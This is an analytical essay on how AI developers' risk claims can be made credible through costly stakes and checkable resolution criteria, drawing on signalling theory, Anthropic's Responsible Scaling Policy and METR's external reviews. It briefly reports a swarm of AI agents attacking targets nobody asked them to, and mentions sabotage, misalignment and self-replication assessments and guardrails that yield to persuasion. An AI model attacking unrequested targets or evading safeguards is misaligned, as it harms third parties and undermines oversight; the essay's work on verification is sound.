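# Costly, checkable commitments for AI developers' risk claims

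## Why AI developers' risk claims are hard to believe, and what a stake changes

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make public statements about the risks of their technology. These risk claims include forecasts of when an ability will arrive, warnings about how much damage it could do, and assurances about the models they sell. Legislators consider risk claims when they draft rules for the industry, investors when they value a company, and customers when they choose what to buy. Very few of these people can check the claims, because the evidence is in unreleased models, internal test results and training records that the developer controls, or depends on events that haven't happened yet.

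Developers also gain or lose depending on what others believe, so outsiders have reason to doubt even an honest developer's claims. One remedy from economics is to attach a stake to the claim, something the developer loses if the claim proves false. The stake can be money, reputation, time or legal standing. Whether it makes the claim more believable depends on its size, the chance that someone catches a false claim, and how much more often a dishonest developer's claims turn out false than an honest one's.

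### Timelines, dangers and safety

A capability timeline predicts when AI will gain some ability, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, gave one to Axios in 2026. He thinks that by the end of 2028, an AI system will more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself when a person tells it to, with no further help. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* quoted this forecast in an attack on Anthropic.

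A danger claim concerns the harm AI could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other danger claims are only probabilities. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct in the next decade above 10%.

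A safety claim is an assurance about a particular model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added guardrails that pass sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The company says these guardrails trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Customers can use this figure to judge how rarely the guardrails will get in their way. It doesn't measure how often the guardrails fail to trigger when they should, which a worried outsider would rather know.

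Some announcements are both danger claims and descriptions of what a company's newest product can do. In April 2026, Anthropic called its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release to the general public, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported, and gave it first to a coalition of large technology companies so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

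### Why a developer might shade the truth, in either direction

AI developers have a reason to predict short timelines when they are seeking investment or hiring. If machines will soon do most research by themselves, a share in the company closest to building them is worth a great deal today, and an ambitious engineer would want to work there. The same company may prefer to predict a later date when a legislature is drafting rules, because a capability that seems ten years away doesn't seem to need a law this session. A later date also gives competitors less reason to hurry.

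Developers also have incentives to claim that their technology is dangerous. Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, pointed to the simplest commercial one in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilization sounds capable of handling routine office work. Danger claims can also limit competition, because if lawmakers conclude that only a few trusted companies should handle such a hazardous product, newcomers are kept out. A reputation for taking danger seriously can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way.

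But developers also have ordinary reasons to play danger down. AI is already unpopular with the American public, and frightened voters ask for strict laws. Buyers may not want to build their business on a product that its own maker calls dangerous. A developer facing a lawsuit would also rather not have said publicly that it foresaw the harm.

Developers are mainly tempted to overstate how safe their models are, because a model that passes its safety tests can go on sale and a delay costs revenue. But a developer can also gain, at least for a while, by describing its own model as unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of doing this with Mythos Preview, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so he had reasons to make the accusation whether or not it was true.

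The public can't simply correct for bias in AI developers' risk claims, because developers don't consistently exaggerate or minimise risk. The likely direction of the error changes with the audience and from month to month, and a company may address investors, regulators and recruits in the same essay.

### The dispute over marketing

Critics have built a substantial case that AI developers' warnings help sell their products. The New Republic noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026. The Next Web found that within about two weeks in June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published warnings that AI was outrunning regulation and filed confidentially to go public. In July, Anthropic ran a commercial about the dangers of AI, which Frank Landymore (2026) covered under the headline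 *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Seymour's essay calls the general pattern "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

This evidence shows that a warning can be profitable, and the more careful critics claim little more. Seymour does not doubt the sincerity of Hubinger or of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales effort "intentional or not". The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything its chief executive publishes will come out near a funding round. It closed another round, of $65 billion, in late May.

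The New Republic also argues that Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and research into how models work, are too mild for someone who truly expects civilization to be at risk within a year or two. It is reasonable to infer his beliefs from his conduct in this way, but the argument is now partly out of date, because by September Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

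On the other side, the writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, relies mostly on people who have nothing to sell. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, and over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology he had helped invent. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, which would be surprising if alarm were so good for business.

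These facts show that the companies did not invent the fear to raise money. They give less support to any particular risk claim. A professor who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe is not endorsing Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months, and someone who was sincere in 2013 may still be wrong in 2026. Individuals also made the sacrifices themselves, so Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his shares supports his own claims but not OpenAI's. If anything, when a researcher gives up money to warn against an employer, that employer's assurances of safety become less credible.

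Amodei writes that Anthropic has itself at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead. Platformer reported that the company gave $100 million in usage credits to the Mythos Preview partners and another $4 million to open-source security projects. In November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research continues.

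Lifland's estimate, unlike the other, measures how much safer the delay makes the world. The delay's value as evidence of sincerity depends instead on how much it costs Anthropic, and an expensive sacrifice can do almost nothing for safety. Still, the continuing research reduces the commercial cost as well as the safety benefit. The credits call for a similar discount, because the computing power behind them may cost Anthropic well below their list price, and because they give some of the largest customers in the world access to the product.

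A developer's motives and sincerity don't settle whether its claims are true. For Mythos Preview, outside testing was more informative than either. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who suspected hype and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, soon tested it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a step up over earlier models, with significant gains in simulated multi-step attacks.

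Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen benchmarks. In writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a known weakness, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding weaknesses, but the evidence for that was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations ran 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just paid for an enormous amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws given the same budget. In curl, a code library that people and other AI tools had already combed through, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The claim about writing exploits therefore held up well while the claim about finding weaknesses remained unclear, a difference that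 the argument over marketing could not have revealed.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The Next Web remarks that publishing safety research and calling for international coordination costs nothing. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they cost the same whether they are true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard model in 1982. In it, a sender who knows the facts sends a free, non-binding message to a receiver who doesn't know them and has to act. As *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises the result, messages carry less information as the two parties' aims diverge and eventually carry none, a state theorists call babbling.

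Suppose the danger of a model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants precautions that exactly match it. The developer knows the danger and wants precautions 0.1 higher than that, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals more. It can say "low" or "high". If the public expects the developer to say "low" whenever the danger is below some cut-off t, it responds to "low" with precautions of t/2, the average of that range, and to "high" with (1 + t)/2, the average of the rest. This arrangement is stable only if a developer exactly at the cut-off doesn't care which word it uses, so its preferred level, t + 0.1, must lie midway between the two levels of precaution. Solving for t gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3.

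The developer therefore says "high" 70% of the time, and the public learns only that the danger exceeds 0.3. If the developer wants precautions 0.25 higher, the cut-off drops to zero, so the developer says "high" whatever it knows and the public learns nothing. For a developer that wants lighter rules, the same results hold with "high" and "low" swapped. In this example the public at least knows which way the developer leans, but with real risk claims it often doesn't.

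Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other sources of credibility from the economic literature, including a reliable record and repeated dealings. A developer that expects to make many claims has a reason to protect its reputation, which is therefore already a stake of sorts. Reputation is a weaker stake for a company that thinks one or two more models will decide everything.

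A costly signal is an act or promise that costs more for someone whose claim is false than for someone whose claim is true. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring, in which a degree can inform an employer even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. The glossary of *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the message in a signalling game as having "a price that differs by type". That difference makes the signal informative. A television commercial about AI risk is expensive, but it costs a truthful developer and an untruthful one the same, so a viewer can infer very little from the expense.

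Sarita Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied this reasoning to AI companies. Rosenstock argued that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent by themselves, because their meaning depends on whether the companies that issue them behave differently from those that don't. One test of a signal is how easily a company could send it without doing what it stands for. Rosenstock also noted that a company might not survive in the market if it sent a signal expensive enough to be hard to fake.

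### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie and colleagues, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts costly signals by when and how the sender incurs their costs. It is mainly about governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release language models.

Tied hands cost the sender something only if it breaks its word. For example, a company that publicly commits to testing every model before release faces embarrassment only if it fails to do so. Sunk costs, such as money spent on testing facilities or on meeting a licensing requirement, come at the start and are never recovered. Installment costs fall due over time, as when a company accepts continuing verification of its systems or keeps accounts of how it uses the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can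 recover them later depending on how it behaves. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. A company earns that money back if it uses the interpretability to make better and safer products, but not if it invested only for show.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest (2026) examine the same four types in a harder setting, asking how the United States could convince rival nations that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a tied-hands promise reassures only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what even a highly aggressive government would expect to gain. Otherwise, such a government could make the promise, wait until it has the advantage and then break it. They add that power can shift, so a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to whoever controls the new technology.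 Intentions can also shift as leaders change their minds or lose their jobs, which can make an earlier signal outdated even if it was accurate when sent.

Both complications also apply to companies. A developer that expects its next model to transform the economy will not worry much about a fine set at this year's prices. A safety claim that was accurate under one chief executive, for one version of a model, may no longer be accurate once either is replaced.

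The four types also help clarify the dispute over spending and delays. Safety research is a sunk or installment cost, which the company pays whether its risk claims are true or false. Such spending separates sincere developers from insincere ones only if the insincere find it less worthwhile, and Amodei's account of recruits and customers suggests that any company with a convincing reputation for safety recovers some of the money. A delay has a similar limit. It gives up something real, so it rules out a developer that cares about neither safety nor seeming safe, but it doesn't show which of the two motivates the developer. Tied hands are more promising for risk claims because the size of the developer's loss depends on whether the claim turns out to be true.

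### How large the stake must be

Simple algebra gives the condition for a stake to work. Let B be the benefit of being believed, and suppose it is the same for every developer. The developer puts up a stake S and forfeits it if the claim is false and someone detects that. Let d be the chance that a false claim is detected. Let p_h be the chance that an honest developer's claim is false, since honest people make mistakes, and p_l the chance that a dishonest developer's claim is false.

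An honest developer that makes the claim expects to gain B and to lose d × p_h × S. It goes ahead if the gain is larger, which means S must be below B/(d p_h). A dishonest developer expects to lose d × p_l × S, and it stays silent only if this exceeds B, which means S must be above B/(d p_l). The stake separates the two when it lies between these limits:

B/(d p_l) < S < B/(d p_h)

Suppose being believed is worth $100 million to a developer, outsiders detect half of all false claims, and an honest developer's claim proves false 10% of the time and a dishonest developer's 80%. The honest developer then has a 5% chance of losing its stake, and the dishonest one a 40% chance. The stake must exceed $250 million ($100 million divided by 0.4) to deter the dishonest developer, and stay below $2 billion ($100 million divided by 0.05) for the honest one to gain from making the claim. At a stake of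 $500 million, the honest developer expects to lose $25 million, leaving a net gain of $75 million. The dishonest one expects to lose $200 million to gain $100 million, so it has no reason to make the claim. Outsiders who see a developer accept the stake can therefore infer that it is honest.

If the stake is below $250 million, both developers will make the claim, so accepting the stake doesn't distinguish them. If it is above $2 billion, neither will, and the public loses a warning or an assurance that was probably true. This example quantifies Rosenstock's worry about the market.

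| Situation | d | p_h | p_l | Lower limit for S | Upper limit for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $250 million | $2 billion |
| Weak detection | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $2.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Chances close together | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $400 million | $500 million |

When outsiders are less likely to catch a false claim, both limits on the stake rise by the same factor. If they catch one false claim in twenty instead of one in two, the stake has to be ten times larger. A suitable stake still exists in theory, but a developer may not have $2.5 billion to put at risk, or no court or contract may be able to take it. A dishonest developer would then still gain from making a false claim.

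The required stake also depends on the benefit of being believed, and $100 million is probably too low a figure for a major claim by a leading company. The Next Web gave Anthropic's reported valuation in mid-2026 as $965 billion. A claim that raised this figure by 1% would be worth nearly $10 billion to the company's owners, and with the other numbers unchanged, the stake would have to exceed $24 billion. A dishonest developer may also gain more from being believed than an honest one does, which would raise the lower limit on the stake but not the upper limit. In the worked example, the two limits meet once the dishonest developer stands to gain eight times as much.

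Raising d is therefore often cheaper than raising S. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, can be read as making this point. It called for urgent research on how developers and governments could show that they pose no significant danger to third parties. Brundage wanted outsiders to have high confidence that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one or let thieves take its technology. He wanted them to be equally confident that its statements about its tests, its precautions and the uses of its systems are complete and accurate, and that any turn towards deliberate harm would be visible early enough for others to act.

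Brundage thought this inherently difficult. One AI system has countless uses, harmless and harmful, and the information that would prove good conduct may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen deceived regulators about emissions even though cars are a much narrower technology. Neutral auditors could help by confirming a claim without publishing all the evidence behind it. Brundage also proposed a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, modeled on the bounties the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. A laboratory that showed its auditors a different model from the one it used would then have to trust every employee who knew to keep quiet. Ideally, such a scheme would rarely pay out, because developers would expect to get caught and so wouldn't try to deceive anyone. In the condition above,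 raising d from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the necessary stake from $2.5 billion to $250 million.

Better detection cannot help when p_h and p_l are close together. The upper limit divided by the lower limit always equals p_l/p_h, whatever the benefit and the chance of detection. In the worked example that ratio is eight, which leaves plenty of room for error in setting the stake. When p_h is 0.4 and p_l is 0.5, the range runs only from $400 million to $500 million, and nobody can estimate the benefit of being believed precisely enough to set a stake within it. When the two chances are equal, there is no range. This is roughly the case for forecasts about technology so new that an honest expert does hardly better than a bluffer.

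The algebra also assumes that nobody mistakes a true claim for a false one. Suppose the adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a claim was false, wrongly rules 5% of true claims false. The honest developer's chance of forfeiting the stake rises from 5% to 9.5%, and the upper limit falls from $2 billion to about $1.05 billion. The lower limit barely changes. These errors almost entirely affect honest developers, because they make most of the true claims.

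### Lying and being wrong

Whether a developer loses its stake depends only on whether its claim proves false, and a sincere developer can be wrong. The labels "honest" and "dishonest" therefore overstate what a stake can show. Rosenstock warned against tying a signal's meaning to the sender's intention, because then nobody can question the signal without accusing the sender of bad faith. Much of the marketing dispute has taken this form.

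A developer might sincerely believe its claim has a 10% chance of being false when the real chance is 80%. Faced with a stake of $500 million, it makes the same calculation as the honest developer in the example, expects to come out $75 million ahead, and makes the claim. On average, it will lose $100 million. The stake does not deter this developer because it decides based on its own estimate of the risk, even though its losses depend on the actual risk. Outsiders who took its acceptance of the stake as proof of accuracy would be misled, even though the developer never lied. People who have devoted their careers to a technology could plausibly be overconfident in this way.

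Punishing honest errors gives a company reason to test more thoroughly and consult its own sceptics before it speaks, and a company that keeps losing stakes will eventually revise its opinion of its own judgement. But the same rule also punishes candour about uncertainty. Suppose "more likely than not" in Clark's forecast means 60%. Even if that estimate is right, the event will fail to happen on time in four cases out of ten. If the adjudicator counts every miss as a false claim, p_h is 0.4, and with the other numbers of the worked example, the upper limit on the stake falls from $2 billion to $500 million. If a larger stake were required, a careful forecaster would say nothing or move the date to 2035, which would make the forecast safer but much less useful.

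## Making a risk claim checkable

A developer can lose its stake only if someone can show that its claim was false, and most risk claims are too vague for that. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards stop people from using its model for serious cyberattacks. If a gang later uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the developer can reply that the attack wasn't serious, or that the gang used the model for only part of it. A critic can also call the claim false after one trivial lapse, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

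### Rewriting a vague claim

To make this claim checkable, the developer first has to define what it is measuring. It could measure the share of harmful requests that get a working exploit from the model. The claim also has to specify how much effort people put in, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply after two hours of persuasion. Even a precise figure can be incomplete. For example, Anthropic's 5% figure for Claude Fable 5's guardrails leaves out the attacks that the guardrails miss.

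The claim then needs a time period, a model version and a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for judging the claim true or false. A good criterion also covers awkward cases, such as a developer withholding its records. The developer should name the adjudicator before anyone knows the result, because afterwards each side will prefer a judge who agrees with it. The adjudicator must be able to test the same product that customers use, and somebody has to hear appeals. Tests also go out of date, so the claim needs a rule for revisions. The simplest rule is that the developer can adopt a new test for future claims, but the adjudicator still judges the old claim by the old test.

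With these parts in place, the claim might read:

> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, the version of the model on general sale will produce a working exploit for no more than 2% of 1,000 harmful requests. A named outside laboratory will choose the requests, keep them secret from the developer and spend two hours on each. It will use ordinary customer accounts and may inspect the developer's logs. The claim is false if the laboratory obtains more than 20 working exploits or the developer refuses it access. Either side may appeal within 14 days to three experts both sides named today. If the developer changes this test, the laboratory will still publish the result of the original.

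The tests would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. A shorter version, with 100 requests and a limit of two exploits, would often give the wrong result. A model with a true failure rate of 3%, which breaks the promise, would pass the shorter test 42% of the time. A model with a rate of 1% would fail it 8% of the time. With 1,000 requests, those error rates drop to about 3% and less than 0.2%. Wrong rulings against honest developers lower the largest stake they will accept, so the longer test may be worth the extra time.

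The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It doesn't cover an attacker who spends two weeks on the model, or one who asks only for pieces that look harmless. The developer could keep this promise and the harm the public feared could still happen. A developer that writes its own criterion can also choose an easy one.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A real claim about how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic comes fairly close to this form. The speedup matters because models that help build their successors could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains several capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic will consider the threshold for automated research met if its models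 could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

For progress to count as a dramatic acceleration under the policy, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

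Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. A developer moving at double that pace would make two ninefold gains in a single year, or 81-fold in total.

Other measures of the same speed-up give very different numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, pointed out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026) still concluded, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold in informal polls in October.

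*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a twelvefold speed-up of researchers may be compatible with a doubling of overall AI progress. Progress comes partly from training models with more computing power, which doesn't depend on how fast researchers work, so methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four- to ninefold. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raised Cotra's rough estimate to about tenfold. A developer that promised to act when AI "doubled research speed" could therefore be far past that threshold or far short of it, depending on what it chose to measure.

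Anthropic's definition is much better than that phrase, but the company itself decides whether the threshold has been met. Under the policy, the threshold is met if "we determine" that it is, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on each risk report. Once models cross the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report it has significantly redacted. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

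### The April and July rewordings

Anthropic changed the definition twice in 2026. In April it reworked how it would measure the threshold. It described that month's edits as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that this one included some substantive changes. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress would have fallen to half its old pace because good ideas were running out, and AI tools brought it back up to the old pace. The tools would have doubled progress compared with a world without them, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic's reason was that the trend might continue at a steady pace.

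The reasoning is sound if the purpose is to detect runaway self-improvement, as Anthropic says it is, though it adds that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the July change also removed one way of crossing the threshold. It took effect on 8 July, and the August risk report covered the company's models as of 15 July. That timing doesn't show a bad motive, but Anthropic could easily have removed the suspicion of one by also stating whether its models would have crossed the threshold under the previous wording.

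The policy doesn't require such a statement. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic must record them in a changelog. The changelog summarises the April and July edits but doesn't print the old definition beside the new one. It also lists older changes. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own didn't justify stronger safeguards, so it made reaching that threshold a prompt for further testing only. In the same update, it stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. A policy that never changed would soon be useless, since developers do learn that their early thresholds were badly drawn. But if a developer can revise a promise at any time, whether the promise holds depends on the developer's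 willingness to keep it.

### The February and August risk reports

METR began checking Anthropic's published risk assessments in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. Drafts can change during a review, making it unclear which claim the reviewer judged. In March 2026, when Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and listed the differences.

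METR made its most critical finding in May 2026, about Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought revealed little because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

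METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. An adjudicator who rules only on whether a claim is true would have passed this one, and Anthropic would have had no reason to improve its survey. For safety claims, the adjudicator should rule separately on whether the evidence is adequate, because a developer that reaches the right answer by a poor method may be wrong about the next model.

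By August the question was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors. METR also saw the private version. Brinsa recounts that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the main measures Anthropic relied on. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

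The public sentence wasn't false, because 1.97 is less than 2. But if an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.3, which is modest for such a quantity, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2, or somewhat less if the estimate tends to run high. A reader of the public version would probably have guessed a much lower chance. The sentence also covered only the speed-up at the time, whereas the threshold includes an expected doubling. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

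It is hard to penalize this kind of misstatement with a stake. The developer keeps its money if the resolution criterion is whether a sentence was literally true. Judging whether a reasonable reader would have been misled gives the adjudicator much more discretion, and an honest developer can't predict the ruling. It would be better to change what the developer must publish. Anthropic could have given its central estimate and the probability it put on exceeding two, and an outsider could have scored both.

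### METR's November estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more evidence than the earlier reviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

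| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Most choices fit the data about equally well |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | Two possible explanations |

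The confidence interval covers only the error in each model's score, so it is narrower than the real uncertainty. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) added that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

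Outsiders could not have reached this result on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. An adjudicator limited to public products would have had to judge the claim without the most relevant data.

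Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold. She summarised the test as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation. But the policy also requires progress to be double the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. The current pace is only about 1.7 times that. To be double 1.2, progress would have to reach 2.4 times the old pace, and METR's range extends to 3.

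So two careful readers with the same estimate could rule differently, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be above or below the threshold. A resolution criterion for a quantity this uncertain should state how sure the adjudicator must be. For example, the threshold could count as met once an outside evaluator puts the probability of a doubling above 50%, or above 20% if the purpose is early warning.

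Anthropic had already written in a securities filing, where false statements can bring legal liability, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, on 10 November, it amended the filing to report its own conclusion that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

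The definition reasonably allows this, because a warning that arrives only after the event is of little use. But an outsider can't check an expectation that has no date or probability. A developer on a rising trend will always expect a doubling at some point, and it can decide when that expectation is strong enough to announce. The words "or expect" would be checkable if Anthropic had to state, in every risk report, its probability that progress would double within the next six months. Readers could then compare the August figure with the November one, and later with what happened.

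### Who can change a review, and who pays for it

Anthropic's power over METR's documents varied in the autumn of 2026. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their work. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

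A developer that can veto reviews can distort the record without editing any of them, because readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell how many it blocked. A right to redact does less damage when the reviewer may disclose where each redaction was made. Anthropic's newer terms for METR are therefore an improvement. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the findings of the six METR staff who now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes.

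Anthropic's written policy gives formal external reviewers more freedom than METR had in October. A reviewer receives the whole risk report, except anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer assesses both the argument and the redactions, including whether the reasons given for the redactions are convincing and whether the redactions hide anything important to a disagreement. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer and can demand a review. Otherwise, the policy requires external review only when a model has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. That requirement didn't apply while Anthropic maintained that the speed-up was under two. METR's reviews of the August report went ahead because Anthropic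 chose to have them.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies provide access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. Its money comes from elsewhere. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* recorded about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. This arrangement avoids the familiar problem of auditors being lenient with clients that pay them. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work, and a developer can withdraw access more easily than it can break a contract with a paid auditor.

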